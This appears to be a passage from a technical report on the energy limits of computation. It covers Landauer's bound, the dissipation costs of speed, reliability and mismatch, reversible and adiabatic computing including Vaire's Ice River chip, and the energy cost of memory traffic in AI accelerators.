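Ordinary chips also lose energy because their control signals, such as the square wave of a clock, look the same forwards and backwards in time. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (Riechers, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect. In stochastic thermodynamics, if a process releases heat Q, the reverse process under the reversed signal is exp(Q/kT) times less likely. If the signal is its own reverse, a pulse that reliably turns 1 into 0 will also turn 0 into 1 with a probability of about exp(−Q/kT). A reset must keep that probability below the allowed error probability ε, so turning a 1 into a 0 releases at least kT ln(1/ε) of heat.

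Half of all random bits are 1s, so the average is half this amount, or 28.8 kT at an error rate of 10^-25. Riechers and colleagues estimate from measured faults that present chips make fewer than one error in 10^26 operations, which implies a loss of at least 30 kT in nearly every elementary operation. Running the clock more slowly does not reduce this loss. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) analyzed two models of erasure under symmetric control, and both satisfied the bound.

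The bound does not apply to an operation that undoes itself when repeated, such as inverting a bit. An asymmetric signal can also avoid it. For example, a controller can lower the barrier, tilt the wells, raise the barrier and then remove the tilt. In reverse, the same steps would randomise the bit instead of resetting it. This saves energy overall only if the asymmetric signal itself takes little energy to produce. Riechers and colleagues also show that building a reliable result from many unreliable parts makes the tradeoff worse once the heat from all the parts is counted.

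### The cost of speed

A particle that moves through a fluid meets a drag force proportional to its speed. Moving it the same distance in half the time therefore doubles the force and the heat. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, found the least work W needed to erase a bit in a time τ, assuming full control over the shape of the wells:

ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

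Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position before erasure. For two narrow wells, it is the square of half the distance between them. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly random motion spreads out the particle's possible positions.

For wells one micrometre apart and a diffusion coefficient of 0.25 square micrometres per second, roughly right for a two-micrometre bead in water, Var(x)/D is one second. The least possible excess over kT ln 2 is then at most 0.2 kT for a ten-second erasure, between 0.5 and 2 kT for a one-second erasure, and at least 50 kT for an erasure lasting a hundredth of a second. The lower bound applies to very fast erasures because the controller only has to push the particle just past the boundary between the wells, which halves the distance and cuts the loss to a quarter.

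Proesmans and colleagues calculate that the excess work was 5.7 times the minimum in the bead experiment of Bérut and colleagues, and 3.1 times the minimum in the feedback trap. The optimal procedures require sudden jumps in the shape of the wells, which real equipment can only approximate.

This penalty is much smaller in small devices because it depends on the square of the distance. With the same diffusion coefficient, wells 10 nanometres apart would allow an erasure 10,000 times faster for the same excess heat. A similar formula covers memories that jump between separate states. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, a 2024 paper by Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, reviews such "speed limits". For the erasure of a random bit, the simplest one gives a minimum excess of kT/(2A), where A is the average number of jumps between the states during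 the process. A memory that jumps 1,000 times while its barrier is down could have an excess as low as 0.0005 kT. Speed alone therefore does not explain how much heat present chips produce.

Slowing down does not always save energy. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which heat rose in proportion to the duration of the process. This would be because a powered cell leaks current for as long as it is on. Speeding up has a limit too. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) examines a single particle strongly coupled to its surroundings and finds that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the two to reach equilibrium, so stronger coupling cannot entirely remove the extra heat from running faster.

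Regularity also requires dissipation. Wolpert and colleagues give a bound for systems in a steady state. If a current, such as the movement of a molecular motor, varies by 1% around its average, the system must dissipate at least 20,000 kT over the period measured. Yadav, Caravelli and Wolpert (2024) note in *Mismatch cost of computing* that this bound does not cover deterministic processes such as algorithms, so it does not set a minimum dissipation for each logical step.

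### Mismatch cost

A device can be slow and reliable and still waste energy because its designer expected different data. The heat it releases for each input depends on how it is built, so it wastes least for one particular distribution of inputs. Mismatch cost is the additional loss when it receives another:

mismatch cost = kT [D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)]

Here p is the actual distribution of inputs and q is the one that suits the device best. Primes mark these distributions after the operation. D(p‖q) is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all states. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge.

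A reset leaves every bit at 0, so the second term disappears. A device optimized for the expected input probabilities releases kT ln(1/q) of heat for an input with expected probability q. The table compares, in units of kT, a device designed for equal numbers of 0s and 1s with one designed for 90% 0s.

| | Designed for 50% 0s | Designed for 90% 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when the bit is 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
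| Heat when the bit is 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Average if half the bits are 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Average if 90% of the bits are 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The second device does well on the data it was made for, but on evenly mixed data it releases 1.20 kT, of which 0.69 kT is the Landauer minimum and 0.51 kT is mismatch cost. The first device has a mismatch cost of 0.37 kT on data that are 90% 0s. This accounts for the difference between Norton's figure of 0.69 kT for a memory with equal wells and the standard minimum of 0.33 kT.

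A designer who does not know what data to expect can minimise the worst case. Yousef, Ansbacher and Wolpert (2026) prove in *Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes* that for any deterministic operation the lowest achievable worst case is kT ln L, where L is the largest number of inputs that share an output. This is 0.69 kT for a reset, where L is 2, and 1.10 kT for an AND gate, where L is 3. The total also depends on how the designer divides a computation. For an AND of 16 inputs, the worst case is 11.1 kT if one device performs the whole operation, but at least 16.5 kT if 15 gates do.

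### Whole circuits and real computers

Dividing a computer into parts wastes energy even when each part is ideal. Suppose two bits always have the same value and separate devices erase them. Together the bits hold only k ln 2 of entropy, but each device releases kT ln 2 of heat because it has no access to the other bit. The total is twice what an ideal device erasing both bits together would release.

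Condon and colleagues show that this can create a trade-off between speed and energy. They compare two ways of computing the AND of many random inputs and then clearing all the intermediate results. A tree of gates combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 inputs take 10 stages. A chain combines a running result with one input at a time and takes 1,023 stages. The tree's entropy production grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the chain's stays below a fixed limit. After a few inputs, the chain's running result is almost always 0, so clearing it releases very little heat. They also design a circuit that sorts numbers with no entropy production if every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. These results assume infinitely slow gates that can have any pattern of heat release the second law allows, which is far from what CMOS can do.

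No single design can remove the mismatch cost of a clocked computer, because each clock cycle repeats the same physical process. The ideal distribution q therefore stays fixed while the actual distribution changes as the computation proceeds. The mismatch cost can also be large. Yadav and colleagues prove that its worst case is at least the difference in heat between a device's hottest and coolest inputs, minus kT times the logarithm of the number of states. If one state of a two-state device released 1,000 kT more heat than the other, the worst case would be at least 999 kT. Two papers from 2026 extend the method beyond logic circuits. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* applies it to components that exchange messages, and *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* applies it to a statistical calculation with continuous inputs.

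David Wolpert and his 18 co-authors conclude that Landauer's bound is "almost useless" for analysing real computers. A device can reach the bound only if its designer is free to use any physical process, but real computers have to finish on time, follow a clock and use parts with limited connections. Nearly all of their heat is entropy production. Wolpert and colleagues contrast them with ribosomes, which build proteins in cells and come within about a factor of ten of the bound. They expect the constraints on real computers to become the main limit on efficiency as technology improves, but their theory does not yet account for the heat of any commercial chip.

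### Physical law or technology?

Each of the three costs has a part that follows from physical law and a part that engineers can change.

| Cost | Set by physical law | Set by technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A stored bit needs a barrier of about kT ln(1/ε) | Losing the barrier energy at each switch; using a symmetric clock |
| Speed | Erasure in a finite time releases more than the minimum | The size of the excess, which depends on distance, friction and leakage |
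| Design | A device wastes energy on data it does not suit | The choice of expected data, and the division into gates and cycles |

The figure of 1 eV per operation is therefore a technology limit for circuits that discard their signal energy, as nearly all present chips do. None of the laws in the table requires a slow, well-matched reset to use much more energy than kT ln 2, excluding the energy used by the control apparatus.

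## Reversible computing: avoiding erasure and recovering energy

Reversible computing aims to save energy in two ways. It uses only steps that can be undone, which avoids the heat of erasing bits along the way, and its circuits return most of their signal energy to the power supply instead of losing it each time they switch. The second saving is currently much larger. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) cites an industry roadmap on which the typical signal energy in conventional CMOS stops falling around 2030, at about 2 × 10^-16 joules, or 70,000 times the Landauer bound.

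### Logical and physical reversibility

An operation is logically reversible if each output could have come from only one input. A process is physically reversible if it produces no entropy overall. Neither property guarantees the other. An ordinary CMOS inverter is logically reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, but it converts its signal energy into heat each time it switches. Resetting a random bit is logically irreversible, but if done very slowly it can produce almost no net entropy, because the surroundings gain only about as much entropy as the memory loses. Logical reversibility therefore removes a lower limit on the heat an operation must release, but does not save energy by itself.

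The usual definition of reversibility requires every possible input to have its own output, which is stricter than physically necessary. For example, a gate that writes "A or B" into a third memory cell overwrites unknown data if the cell might hold anything. But if the cell always starts at 0, the four possible starting states lead to four different final states, and the gate loses no information. In *Generalized Reversible Computing* (2018), Frank calls this conditional reversibility. His main theorem is that an operation can avoid ejecting entropy exactly when it is reversible over the states that actually occur. *A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (2025) restates the theorem in more abstract mathematics.

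### A reversible AND gate

The Toffoli gate takes three bits, A, B and C. It leaves A and B unchanged and inverts C if A and B are both 1.

| A, B | Third bit afterwards if C = 0 | Third bit afterwards if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

With C set to 0, the third bit becomes A AND B. With C set to 1, it becomes NOT (A AND B), or NAND, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. Applying the gate twice restores the original three bits, so it loses no information, whereas an AND gate that overwrites random inputs loses 1.19 bits on average.

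The drawback is the extra memory. The gate needs a blank third bit for its output, and A and B stay in memory afterwards. A long calculation made of such gates would fill the machine with intermediate results, and erasing them in the ordinary way would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer thought that saving everything only postponed the erasure.

### Bennett's method: compute, copy, run backwards

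Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear the intermediate results without erasing them:

1. Run the calculation forwards with reversible steps, keeping a record of everything that an ordinary machine would discard.
2. Copy the answer onto blank memory, which has no minimum heat.
3. Run the first stage backwards. This turns the record back into blank memory and restores the original input.

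The machine ends up with only the input and the answer. For example, to find A AND B AND C, a Toffoli gate writes A AND B into a blank cell x, and a second gate writes x AND C into a blank cell y. Repeating the first gate returns x to 0, so x can be reused. The calculation takes three gates instead of two.

Bennett estimated that a reversible computation takes about twice as many steps as the original. In the formal proof, which splits each step in two, a calculation of n steps with an answer l symbols long takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. The larger problem is the record, which needs one entry for each of the n steps. For long jobs, Bennett proposed dividing the work into segments and saving the machine's state after each one, so that every segment could reuse the same record space. If the original program uses s units of memory, this reduces the temporary storage from n to about 2√(ns), but each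 original step runs four times. A program with 10^12 steps and 10^6 units of memory would need about 2 × 10^9 units of temporary storage instead of 10^12.

In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory much further by nesting this procedure. To advance two segments, the machine runs the first and saves its state (a checkpoint), runs the second and saves another checkpoint, then reverses the first to clear the middle checkpoint. This takes three runs and leaves one checkpoint. The machine then treats the pair as a single segment and repeats the procedure with pairs of pairs. It can also work in larger groups, which takes less time but more memory. The table gives the totals for a program of 1,024 segments.

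| Group size | Segment runs | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,049 | 11 |
| 4 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

Clearing the record within each segment roughly doubles the work again. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) states that, in general, the reversible version of an ordinary program that takes time T and memory S needs time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T. Using larger groups can make ε as small as desired, but it increases the constant multiplying the memory. The main open problem in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* is whether a general method could keep both time and memory almost proportional to those of the original program. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* considers a compromise that saves memory by erasing a limited number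 of bits.

### What this means for a neural network

Erasure is a much smaller obstacle to reversible computing for a neural network than for a general program, because a network does a great deal of arithmetic for each value it passes on. A network still loses information, since each layer discards the values it received from the one before, and many layers also replace every negative number with zero.

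A layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others performs 10^8 multiply-accumulates, but its output is only 160,000 bits at 16 bits per number. If the machine undoes the layer's intermediate steps and erases only the output, once the next layer has used it, it erases 0.0016 bits per multiply-accumulate. A conventional circuit that erased 30 bits per multiplication would erase 3 × 10^9 bits in the same layer, almost 20,000 times as many.

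The machine could also avoid erasing anything by using Bennett's method for the whole network. With 100 such layers, the saved values for one pass take up 2 megabytes, far less than the space needed for the network's 10^10 weights (the stored numbers by which it multiplies). The main overhead would be running everything a second time in reverse.

A multiply-accumulate is easy to undo if the machine still has the two factors, because subtracting their product recovers the old sum. This works exactly for whole numbers. Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result, so a reversible version would have to keep the lost digits or use a wider sum. The machine also has to clear the multiplier's scratch bits, which roughly doubles the number of gate operations. Training also loses information when it overwrites the weights, but the loss per multiplication is usually small because each weight is used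 in very many multiplications between updates.

### Adiabatic switching

None of this saves energy unless the circuits can recover the energy they put into their signals. In CMOS, a wire and the transistors attached to it act as a capacitor, a device that stores charge. To write a 1, an ordinary circuit suddenly connects this capacitor to a supply at voltage V. If the capacitor has capacitance C, the supply delivers energy CV². Half of this is stored in the capacitor, and the other half becomes heat in the resistance of the path. Writing a 0 later turns the stored half into heat too.

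Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so that only a small voltage difference ever drives the charge through the resistance. If the ramp lasts a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I flowing through resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the loss over the whole ramp is:

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) CV²

The formula is approximate and holds when t is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural charging time. For a capacitance of 10^-15 farads and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, RC is 10 picoseconds. With a one-volt signal, a sudden switch loses 5 × 10^-16 joules. A ramp lasting one nanosecond loses 10^-17 joules, which is 50 times less but still about 3,500 times the Landauer bound.

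Logical reversibility matters again when the circuit has to remove the signal. To drain a capacitor gently, the circuit must connect it to a supply that starts at the same voltage and then ramps down. It can do so only if another signal indicates whether the capacitor holds a 0 or a 1. A circuit that has lost this information will sometimes connect points at different voltages, and charge then rushes between them as it does in an ordinary chip. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, notes that an adiabatic gate that erases information therefore loses an amount of energy closer to the whole signal energy than to kT ln 2.

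Even so, a neural network could tolerate some erasures. If erasing each of the layer's 160,000 output bits dissipated 2 × 10^-16 joules, the loss would average 3.2 × 10^-19 joules per multiply-accumulate. NVIDIA's Rubin chip uses about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules per 4-bit multiply-accumulate, roughly 400,000 times as much.

The power supply that produces the ramps must also take energy back. The usual proposal is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Frank and Edwards describe a design that combines several resonating circuits to produce a waveform with gradual ramps and flat tops. In simulation with a simple load, its quality factor was about 3,000, meaning it lost a small fraction of a percent of its energy per cycle. Real loads are harder to drive because the capacitance connected to the resonator changes with the data. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible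 Logic* (2026) uses resistors to damp the resulting disturbances and puts the share of energy recycled from one clock cycle to the next at about 29/30.

### Trading watts for grams

Halving the speed of an adiabatic circuit doubles t, which halves the energy per operation. The circuit also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Interviewees often describe this fourfold drop in power as a drop in energy. Hannah Earley, whose company Vaire is developing reversible chips, told First Principles that slowing the clock by a factor of two reduces "your energy by a factor of four", which is true of power but not of energy per operation.

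Suppose a device of mass m performs f operations per second, using E joules per operation, and a designer wants the same total speed from devices that run k times slower.

- Each operation takes E/k joules.
- Each device draws (E/k) × (f/k) = Ef/k² watts.
- Matching the original speed takes k devices, which together draw Ef/k watts and have a mass of km.

Total power falls k-fold and mass rises k-fold. For an adiabatic processor that starts at one kilowatt and one kilogram, this gives:

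| Slowdown k | Total power | Mass | Operations per joule | Operations per second per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 W | 1 kg | 1 × | 1 × |
| 10 | 100 W | 10 kg | 10 × | 1/10 × |
| 100 | 10 W | 100 kg | 100 × | 1/100 × |

The rule applies only to the circuits. Much of a server's mass is metal for cooling, packaging and power delivery, and cooler circuits need less of it and can be packed closer together. In *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, Earley says the real performance gains would come from stacking many layers of circuitry, which heat limits in conventional designs. A moderate slowdown might therefore add little to the mass of a complete machine, but at a slowdown of 100 the circuits are likely to account for most of the mass.

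Adding devices helps only if they can work at the same time. Earley expects little or no benefit for serial programs, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Neural networks suit the method better, because the 10^8 multiplications in the example layer do not depend on each other. A designer can spread them over many slow multipliers, although the layers still have to run in order.

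For a fixed number of devices, the power of adiabatic circuits varies with the square of their speed, so cutting power by a factor of 100 means running 10 times slower. A conventional chip at a fixed voltage would have to run 100 times slower, because its energy per operation stays the same.

### Where leakage ends the gain

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. Slowing an operation k-fold multiplies its leakage loss by k, because the leakage wastes power continuously, but divides its switching loss by k.

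Suppose that at full speed each operation loses 1 unit of energy to switching and 0.001 to leakage. Slowing the circuit tenfold reduces the total from 1.001 to 0.11, and slowing it 32-fold reduces it to 0.063, but slowing it a hundredfold raises it back to 0.11. At the same throughput, a hundredfold slowdown would therefore require ten times the mass of a tenfold slowdown and save no power.

The minimum occurs when the two losses are equal, so leakage accounts for half the power. The largest possible gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the leakage, so doubling it requires transistors that leak a quarter as much. To reduce leakage, Frank and Edwards suggest thicker insulation in the transistors and operation at about 4 kelvin, though such cooling requires a refrigerator. The most efficient speed ranges from kilohertz to tens of megahertz, depending on the transistors, while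 conventional processors run at several gigahertz.

### From simulations to a 4,000-fold goal

The largest claims for reversible CMOS come from simulations and models. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank led a research group, simulated a simple sequential circuit in an old 350-nanometre process. According to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, the adiabatic version could lose as little as 2 × 10^-18 joules per device per cycle, compared with more than 10^-14 for a conventional circuit. That is a roughly 5,000-fold reduction, and the saving stayed above 99% after allowing for the extra circuitry. Sandia also made a test chip in a 180-nanometre process.

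Circuit design matters as much as the process. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites simulations of another kind of reversible circuit, also at 350 nanometres, in which the potential saving was only about tenfold. Frank (2020), in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*, says that almost all circuit families described as adiabatic still switch abruptly at some point, which limits how far their losses can fall. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), for example, simulated one such family and found three losses that do not come from the gradual charging, including a previously unreported redundant charging of the output.

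Frank's own fully adiabatic design avoids such losses, but each circuit can accept new data only once every eight ramps. With one-nanosecond ramps, that is 125 million times per second.

Frank and Edwards made estimates for future chips by combining the industry roadmap with rough models of its transistors. In their preliminary results, adiabatic circuits are up to 21 times as efficient as conventional ones at standard voltages, about 100 times when each technology uses the voltage that suits it best, and about 400 times when both use the voltage that suits the adiabatic circuit. The last figure assumes a chip drawing a hundredth of a watt. A machine built this way would need a very large number of chips or layers to match a modern AI processor, so it would be more efficient but perform fewer operations per gram.

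Clarke reports that Vaire, which Frank has since joined, aims to build an AI processor "approaching 4,000 times" more efficient than conventional equivalents. This projected gain is possible in principle, but no working processor has come near it.

### Ice River

Vaire is a London start-up that Earley founded with Rodolfo Rosini in 2021. Its first test chip, Ice River, contains simple reversible circuits and a resonator to power them. Frank told Science News that it was the first physical chip to combine the two (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation.

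Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip uses a 22-nanometre CMOS process and runs at 500 megahertz. Vaire measured an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. This factor is the power lost with a standard driver, which switches the voltage abruptly, divided by the power lost with the resonator. With the resonator, the adder therefore lost 29% less power, which matches the figure of about 30%, and the capacitor array lost 44% less.

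Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire had used simulations to predict a 50% saving before the chip arrived. Earley told him that the team had focused on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The test is good evidence that an on-chip resonator can recover more energy than it wastes at a useful speed, but much weaker evidence about complete processors. If the comparison changed only the driver, as Quantum Zeitgeist's account suggests, it did not count the extra transistors that a reversible adder needs. A stronger test would compare an optimised reversible circuit with the best conventional circuit for the same task, including the power supply and clock in both.

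The second chip is meant to move towards that by competing on performance, power and area, but Vaire had not published a measurement from it by late November 2026. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026) described the company as having a small team, seed funding and proof-of-concept silicon. Rosini had told Clarke that he expected a product on the market in 2027.

### Superconducting circuits

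Superconductors carry steady currents without resistance, so circuits made from them can lose far less energy than CMOS. *Back to the Future* (2018) cites measurements by Semenov and colleagues of reversible superconducting logic that lost less energy per device than the Landauer minimum. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because the circuits did not erase information. Sandia is exploring a different approach, in which tiny packets of magnetic flux travel along superconducting lines and interact without losing energy. It has made a test circuit for a reversible memory cell, but the work is at a very early stage.

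The energy needed for refrigeration offsets much of the advantage. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the Landauer bound at 4 kelvin. Although the bit is a memory device rather than reversible logic, it illustrates how to account for refrigeration. The flip itself uses 1.9 × 10^-22 joules, but even a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, which is five times the bound at room temperature.

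Practical refrigerators are less efficient. If one used 1,000 joules to remove each joule of heat, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^-19 joules per flip, and the million-fold advantage claimed for the device over today's chips would shrink to about a thousandfold. That could still be worthwhile for a large installation, but it would be much less useful in a portable device, where the refrigerator would probably weigh more than the circuits.

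### The sceptical case

The most serious practical objection to reversible circuits is that they need more switching events than ordinary ones. If a reversible circuit needs m times as many and recovers a fraction r of their energy, it loses m(1 − r) times as much energy as the ordinary circuit. Running everything backwards doubles the switching, so the circuit must recover 50% of the energy to break even. If the switching quadruples, it must recover 75%. The 29% saving on Ice River's adder would not offset either increase if the comparison left out the extra switching. A circuit that recovered 99% would use 1/25 as much energy as an ordinary one, even with four times the switching.

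Designers can also choose where reversibility is worth its overhead. Earley told Clarke that there are "diminishing returns to reversibilizing everything", and Vaire plans hybrid chips in which only the parts that use the most energy are reversible. *RENESIS* similarly compares the energy recovered in each circuit with the overhead of extra lines, leftover bits and uncomputing.

Distributing the clock signal is another difficulty. Ordinary chips use amplifiers, but these would waste the energy that the resonator is meant to save. Ice River instead uses a passive network, where the waveform weakens and distorts over long wires. Earlier reversible designs needed 24 or more separate clock signals. Standard design software does not support reversible circuits, so Vaire's engineers had to lay out part of the chip by hand. Because reversible chips run more slowly, they also need more silicon to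 reach the same speed, which Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News would raise costs.

Saving energy in logic also doesn't reduce the energy used by the rest of the system. In Google's measurements of a median Gemini prompt, the AI chips used less than 60% of the energy, so more than 40% would remain even if the chips used none.

A weaker objection is that reversible circuits cannot work because every real circuit loses some energy. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* describes this as a common misunderstanding, since adiabatic designers promise only that losses shrink as switching slows. Norton's argument that thermal fluctuations force every step to create entropy may set a real limit, but one far below the losses in Sandia's simulations. His example of 20-to-1 odds requires about 3 kT per step, while the best simulated result was nearly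 500 kT per device per cycle.

Researchers built prototype reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, but 30 years later there was still no commercial processor. Sceptics can take this as a sign that the overheads are too great, while Frank blames a lack of support. He told Quanta Magazine, in *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, that public funders thought industry should pay for the work, and industry saw no need because ordinary chips were improving so quickly. Funding has been small, and the $4.5 million that Vaire announced in 2024 is far too little to develop a modern processor. But money would not solve every problem. Frank's own *Introduction to Reversible Computing* begins its list of research challenges with the need for fast, cheap switches that lose much less energy than transistors do at the same speed.

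## How efficient conventional chips are and can become

Nearly all AI runs on conventional CMOS chips, which lose energy by switching transistors, charging wires, leaking current and fetching data from memory. The energy needed for arithmetic has fallen much faster than the energy needed to move data, so a chip may now use far more energy to fetch a number than to multiply by it.

### Where the energy goes

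A picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules, or about 350 million times the Landauer bound. Ho and colleagues collect estimates of 0.0001 to 0.1 pJ for switching one logic gate. A multiplier contains many gates. For *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) laid out a circuit for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in a 5-nanometre-class process and simulated every gate as the circuit processed data from a real network. In the simulation, each multiply-accumulate took 0.246 pJ.

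Raising a wire's voltage to send a 1 and lowering it again loses CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts a one-centimetre wire loses about 1 pJ per cycle. The capacitance per centimetre depends mainly on the wire's proportions and insulation, so making a wire thinner hardly changes it. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Meanwhile, transistors shrank and the total length of wire on a chip grew to kilometres. According to a study they cite, wires already accounted for about half of a microprocessor's switching energy by 2004.

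Leakage was once expected to overtake both. At the 10 nanoamperes per transistor reported for some designs, a chip with 80 billion transistors, like NVIDIA's H100, would waste 520 watts while idle. Manufacturers avoided this by wrapping the transistor's gate around a raised fin of silicon, so that the gate controls the current better. At the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for one such design, from a roughly 10-nanometre process, the same chip would waste about 0.01 watts.

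AI chips keep most of their data in DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The fastest kind is high bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a read-intensive test on three NVIDIA H200 chips. Each chip's memory drew 248 watts on average, about 35% of the chip's 700-watt budget, and delivered 4.52 terabytes per second. Dividing the power by the data rate gives 6.9 picojoules per bit.

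For the same generation of memory, *LLMET* (2026) uses a lower figure, 5.74 pJ, and *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ. The measured figure includes standby power, which may explain part of the difference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a much higher range of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for a 64-bit access, or 20 to 41 pJ per bit, but this comes from a comparison for 45-nanometre chips and overstates the energy of modern stacked memory.

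| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001 to 0.1 pJ |
| One 8-bit multiply-accumulate | 0.25 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Reading one bit from on-chip memory (*LLMET*) | 0.5 to 2.8 pJ |
| Reading one bit from HBM | 3.4 to 6.9 pJ |
| Reading one bit from older off-chip DRAM | 20 to 41 pJ |

### Why fetching a number outweighs using it

Olgun and colleagues' model predicts 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit for HBM4, the memory in NVIDIA's Rubin chip. Fetching a 4-bit weight therefore takes about 26 pJ. At its peak speed, Rubin uses 0.13 pJ for each 4-bit multiply-accumulate, counting all the chip's power. The chip would have to use each weight about 200 times per fetch for the arithmetic to take as much energy as the fetching.

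Memory speed sets an even stricter requirement. NVIDIA gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, enough to read 3.8 × 10^13 weights each second. The chip can do 1.75 × 10^16 multiply-accumulates in that time, so it reaches its peak speed only if it uses each weight it reads about 450 times.

How often a chip can reuse a weight depends on the task. During training, or when a model reads a long prompt, the chip applies each weight to many tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. When the model writes a reply, it produces one token at a time, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for only one token. Operators increase reuse by batching, which means generating replies for many users together so that they share each fetch. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, a separate record of each conversation that the chip must reread for every new token.

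This explains an apparent disagreement at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data dominates AI's energy use. NVIDIA's William Dally, answering a question about training, said that computation uses most of the energy. Both can be right, because each number is reused far more often in training than in writing a reply to a single user.

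Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an unfavourable case, a small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) running on an NVIDIA B300 with conversations about 16,000 tokens long. Each new token requires 3.6 × 10^9 multiply-accumulates, which would take 0.89 millijoules at 0.246 pJ each. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen.

For one user, the chip had to read about 3.9 gigabytes per token. At 6.9 pJ per bit, this takes 215 millijoules, about 240 times the energy of the arithmetic. The researchers attribute most of the remaining energy to the power the board draws during a delay of more than a millisecond per token, caused by software and instruction handling. With sixteen users, reading the conversations took most of the time.

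The researchers work for Exstill, which is designing a rival chip, and their test favors that chip because it runs a small model with standard software on a processor built for large models. They estimate that hand-tuned software would roughly halve their design's advantage. It would not remove the memory traffic, however, because that depends on the size of the model and its cache. Their results work out to 96 to 276 pJ per multiply-accumulate, near or above the top of the 10 to 100 pJ range that *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives for complete processors.

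Smaller transistors tend to widen the gap between the energy needed for arithmetic and the energy needed to move data. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a comparison by Google engineers of the 45- and 7-nanometre generations. The energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy to read a small on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, and the energy to drive a given length of wire by a factor of less than 2. HBM saved energy by placing the memory closer to the processor, but newer versions have saved little more. Olgun and colleagues predict that HBM4 will use almost exactly as much energy per bit as HBM3E when each runs at its top modelled speed.

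### Moving memory closer

Lee (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, warns that the energy of moving data may cap the growth of AI "not by algorithms but by physics" unless designers bring computation closer to the data. Most of this energy depends on distance and voltage, which engineers can change. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) similarly describes an "insurmountable lower bound" on the energy of fetching weights. It calculates that a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes 2.24 joules per token at 20 pJ per bit. At the 6.6 pJ per bit that *LLMET* assumes for the same type of memory, fetching the weights would take 0.74 joules, and one fetch would serve a batch of ten users.

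The most direct improvement is to put the DRAM on top of the processor. Hybrid bonding joins the two chips face to face with copper contacts about 3 micrometres apart, allowing about 110,000 connections per square millimetre. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) reports an energy of 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit, 77% to 83% less than for HBM. At that rate the 7-billion-weight model would need about 0.07 to 0.1 joules per token.

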